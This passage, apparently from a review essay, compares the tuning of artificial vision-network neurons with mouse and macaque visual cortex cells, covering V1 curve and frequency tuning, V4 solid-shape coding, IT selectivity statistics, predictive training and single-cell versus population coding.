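"Similar tuning" is thus a fair description of the neurons' shared preference for a contrast in frequency, but not of their tuning in detail. Applying the same tests to both would allow a closer comparison. Researchers could synthesise varied images for the fifteen network neurons to see whether either half of the image stays the same across them, and could show mice the rotating patterns that the network researchers used.

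The evidence for a similar computation is weaker. Ding and colleagues studied one mouse in which other researchers had recorded the cells' activity and mapped their connections with an electron microscope. They traced connections from 19 cells to 570 others in the same layers of V1. They scored how varied each cell's images were on a scale where a simulated simple cell is 0 and a simulated complex cell is 1. The receiving cell scored 0.16 higher than the sending cell on average. The difference was 0.14 for pairs of cells whose branches ran close together without connecting.

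The two values differ only slightly, but the direction of the difference fits Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that less tolerant cells feed more tolerant ones. The analysis doesn't show whether any cell combines one group of inputs for fine detail with another for coarse detail, as the network neurons do.

The network neurons and the mouse cells may also detect changes in frequency for different reasons. Photographers focus on their subject and often leave the background blurred, and Entezari and Bair point out that this makes blur a strong clue to where the labelled object is. If mouse cells detect changes in frequency because these changes help to separate surfaces, the changes must do so in the natural scenes a mouse sees, such as grass in front of bare ground. Training InceptionV1 on photographs that are sharp throughout would show whether the network neurons depend on blurred backgrounds.

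### Solid shapes in V4 and AlexNet

A study of solid shapes comes closer to running the same experiment on cells and neurons. Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021), in *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, used a genetic algorithm to search for each V4 cell's preferred shape. They began with random three-dimensional shapes, and those that produced strong responses gave rise to slightly altered descendants in the next round. They also drew selected shapes both as solids, with shading, and as flat silhouettes. If S and F are a cell's total responses to the solid and flat versions, its solid preference is

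(S − F) / max(S, F).

A cell that responds twice as strongly to solids as to silhouettes has a score of 0.5, and one that responds only to silhouettes has a score of −1. Of 143 V4 cells, 94 (66%) scored above 0. This was surprising because physiologists had studied V4 for decades in terms of flat shapes and thought that cells represented solid shape only at the end of the ventral stream.

Srinath and colleagues compared the V4 responses with those of AlexNet's neurons and found the highest correlations in the third layer. They ran essentially the same search on 376 neurons in that layer, and the scores had a mean of 0.15 and a distribution that resembled V4's. Many of these neurons had clear preferences for the direction and thickness of a shape's parts, as the V4 cells did.

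A cell could prefer the solid versions just because of their shading. Srinath and colleagues therefore tested 11 cells with random-dot stereograms, in which only the difference between the two eyes' images indicates depth. The mean preference for solids fell from 0.37 to 0.21 but didn't disappear. In a further test, 20 of 25 cells still preferred their best shape to their worst when both looked like glass or chrome. AlexNet can't be tested with stereograms because it receives a single image. Its neurons may prefer gradual shading, which accompanies solid shape in photographs, while at least some V4 cells respond to depth itself.

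AlexNet and V4 may produce similar tuning in different ways. AlexNet has no feedback, so feedforward steps are enough to produce a preference for pictures of solids. V4 could also produce this preference without feedback, but Srinath and colleagues note that feedback from other areas might contribute.

### Mismatches in late layers

The resemblance is less consistent in the last layers, where training on labels has its most direct effect. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (Tripp, 2016) compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from IT, the last stage of the ventral stream. Some properties matched well, including the range of sizes over which a neuron responded and its tolerance to changes in an object's position.

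The statistics of object selectivity were quite different in the network and in IT. The recordings covered 674 IT cells and 806 pictures, and Tripp collected a matching set of responses from each network layer. He described both sets with excess kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme and the rest lie close together. Excess kurtosis measures a cell's selectivity when calculated for that cell across all pictures, and the sparseness of the response to a picture when calculated for that picture across all cells. Sparseness was higher than selectivity in IT, but selectivity was higher in all six network layers.

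Tripp traced the network layers' high average kurtosis to neurons that almost never activated. A neuron that responds equally to 10% of the 806 pictures and not to the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 5. If it responds to only one picture, the value is about 800. A few such neurons are enough to raise a layer's average far above that of the inferotemporal cortex (IT). Training on a thousand separate labels might favour neurons that respond to very few pictures, but the comparison doesn't test this.

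The network neurons also differ from IT cells in how they respond to two objects shown together. An IT cell's response to the pair is usually close to the average of its responses to each object alone. If those are 10 and 2, it responds with about 6. The network neurons' responses typically lay between the average and the sum, so between 6 and 12 in this example. Tripp takes this as a sign that the networks normalise their activations less strongly than the cortex does.

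Covering half of a shape also reduced the networks' responses far more than those of IT cells, though the gap narrowed when Tripp gave the covering pieces a different colour or blurred them to imitate movement. These results come from two networks, from 2012 and 2014, and Tripp could only approximate the pictures the monkeys saw.

### A network that predicts the cells but works differently

Training a network on brain recordings instead of labels might make it resemble the brain more closely. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a large network trained to predict the activity of mouse visual cortex from videos. Ding and colleagues used the same model for their analysis of connections. It has a ten-layer convolutional encoder, a recurrent module (whose output at one moment affects what it computes at the next), and a final stage fitted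 to each mouse. Bertram and colleagues showed the network drifting stripes and moving dot patterns, and compared its internal responses with recordings from the retina and V1.

The encoder was the part of the network least like the brain. Some of its neurons responded strongly to every pattern and direction throughout a trial, and the researchers found no cells that did the same. Averaged over four standard similarity measures, the encoder's layers scored 0.21 to 0.32 against V1, while the recurrent module scored 0.53. The encoder also resembled the retina less than the recurrent module did, although one might expect early layers to correspond to the eye.

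Part of the mismatch arises because the network uses the same filter at every position. This makes the responses within each feature map alike, so they form clusters in the early layers. In V1, response patterns change gradually from cell to cell, without such clusters. The model's final output recovered a smooth arrangement, but too many of its responses were brief bursts.

Bertram and colleagues tested only one model with a limited set of patterns, but their results are strong evidence against inferring that a model computes like the brain because it predicts responses well. They don't undermine the results from the 500 cells that Ding and colleagues retested, since those experiments used other networks and measured the animals' own responses. The analysis of connections does use the model that Bertram and colleagues tested, but it relies only on the model's predictions, and Ding and colleagues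 had checked images derived from such models in three additional mice.

### Noise and feedback

A single network neuron can signal a curve reliably because its response to a given image does not vary. An animal may need many cells with similar tuning to do so, since each cell's firing varies from trial to trial. If the standard deviation of each cell's response is 5 impulses, the average of 25 similar cells has a standard deviation of only 1, provided that their noise is independent.

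Feedback and connections within a layer matter more to the question of class. Nothing outside a network neuron's receptive field can affect its activation. But *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* shows that some V1 cells in mice respond to illusory contours, such as the sides of a triangle that people see between three notched discs, even though there is no contrast in their receptive fields. The paper attributes this to recurrent connections, which fill in the missing part of a pattern. Physiologists map a cell's receptive field with small stimuli shown alone, so other parts of the scene can still influence the cell through its neighbours.

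The surroundings also affect responses to ordinary scenes. *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex* reports that cells in mouse visual cortex are most sensitive to simple image features, but that their responses also depend on how predictable the more complex features are from the surrounding scene. A V1 cell may therefore respond differently to identical edges on a clock and a zebra, whereas a first-layer network neuron responds to both in the same way. Edge detection in early network neurons may thus depend less on class than it does in the brain cells researchers compare them to.

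### Different training aims, similar tuning

Networks can acquire edge filters from labels or from Olshausen and Field's sparse code, so finding such filters in a brain doesn't reveal how the brain acquired them. It might also acquire them by predicting what comes next. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, a network learns to predict the next frame of a film and develops Gabor-like receptive fields. With the frames shuffled, the network no longer formed coherent receptive fields. It therefore needed the frames in order, whereas a sparse code needs only still images.

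*Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* compares a network trained to predict future input with other models, using recordings from awake mice. The predictive network's noise-corrected correlation with the cells' responses was 0.242, compared with 0.189 for a simple baseline fitted directly to the films. It also matched the pattern of connections in V1 better than the other models, including VGG-19, which was trained on labels. This favours prediction as a cause, but not decisively, because the networks differ in architecture as well as training, and even the higher correlation leaves most of the variation in the responses unexplained.

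### Single cells and populations

Comparing a network neuron with a brain cell assumes that single cells are the right thing to study, and neuroscientists disagree about this. Some follow Barlow and Hubel and Wiesel in describing a visual area by what each of its cells detects. Others treat the joint activity of many cells as the code, in which case the tuning of any one cell may be incidental.

*Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) states the objection in terms of rotation. Suppose that cells A and B respond with (0, 0) to a blank patch, (10, 0) to a curve and (0, 10) to an edge. Rotating these points by 45° gives (0, 0), (7.1, 7.1) and (−7.1, 7.1). Rotation preserves the distances between the three responses, so any measure based on those distances is unchanged, and a weighted sum can still recover each feature. But the tuning curves change, because A no longer responds only to curves, and B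 responds equally to curves and edges.

But a real cell can't fire a negative number of impulses, so A would need a baseline of 7.1 in the rotated code. The responses would then be (7.1, 0), (14.1, 7.1) and (0, 7.1). Over the three stimuli, the two cells would fire about three-quarters more impulses on average, including some at a blank patch. If it matters to keep firing low, the code with one feature per cell is better. *Convex Efficient Coding* gives conditions under which an optimal code determines the tuning of individual cells.

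*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends the study of single cells on similar grounds. Biological constraints limit which algorithms a brain can learn and shape the tuning of its cells, so tuning can reveal which algorithm the brain uses. The paper doesn't claim that recording from single cells is the only way to identify the algorithm.

Even a cell with clear tuning may carry more than one feature. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes macaque V4 cells that are excited by one coherent kind of pattern and suppressed by another. For example, a cell might prefer one arrangement of contours and stop firing at another. If it fires at a moderate rate when neither is present, it can signal both by firing more or less. Neuron 3b:379 behaves similarly before its ReLU, with a strongly negative pre-activation for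 curves that face the wrong way. But after the ReLU, the next layer can't distinguish such a curve from a blank patch by this neuron alone. Comparing only what excites the cell and the neuron would miss this difference.

Single neurons sometimes match single cells more closely than we would expect if only the population mattered. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers an explanation. It considers pairs of networks that solve a sufficiently hard task and are "minimal", roughly meaning that they have little spare capacity. It proves that if two neighbouring layers in one network each match their counterparts in the other up to a linear transformation, the single neurons must match too. This rules out a rotation like the one above, because the ReLU between the layers acts on each neuron separately and the network has no spare neurons to compensate.

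The paper extends its theorem to brains only informally, and it's unclear how far the theorem applies even to the networks researchers have studied. InceptionV1 and AlexNet can lose many single neurons with little effect on overall accuracy, which suggests that they are not minimal in this sense. A mouse also needs vision for much more than identifying objects, so its visual system may be solving a different task.
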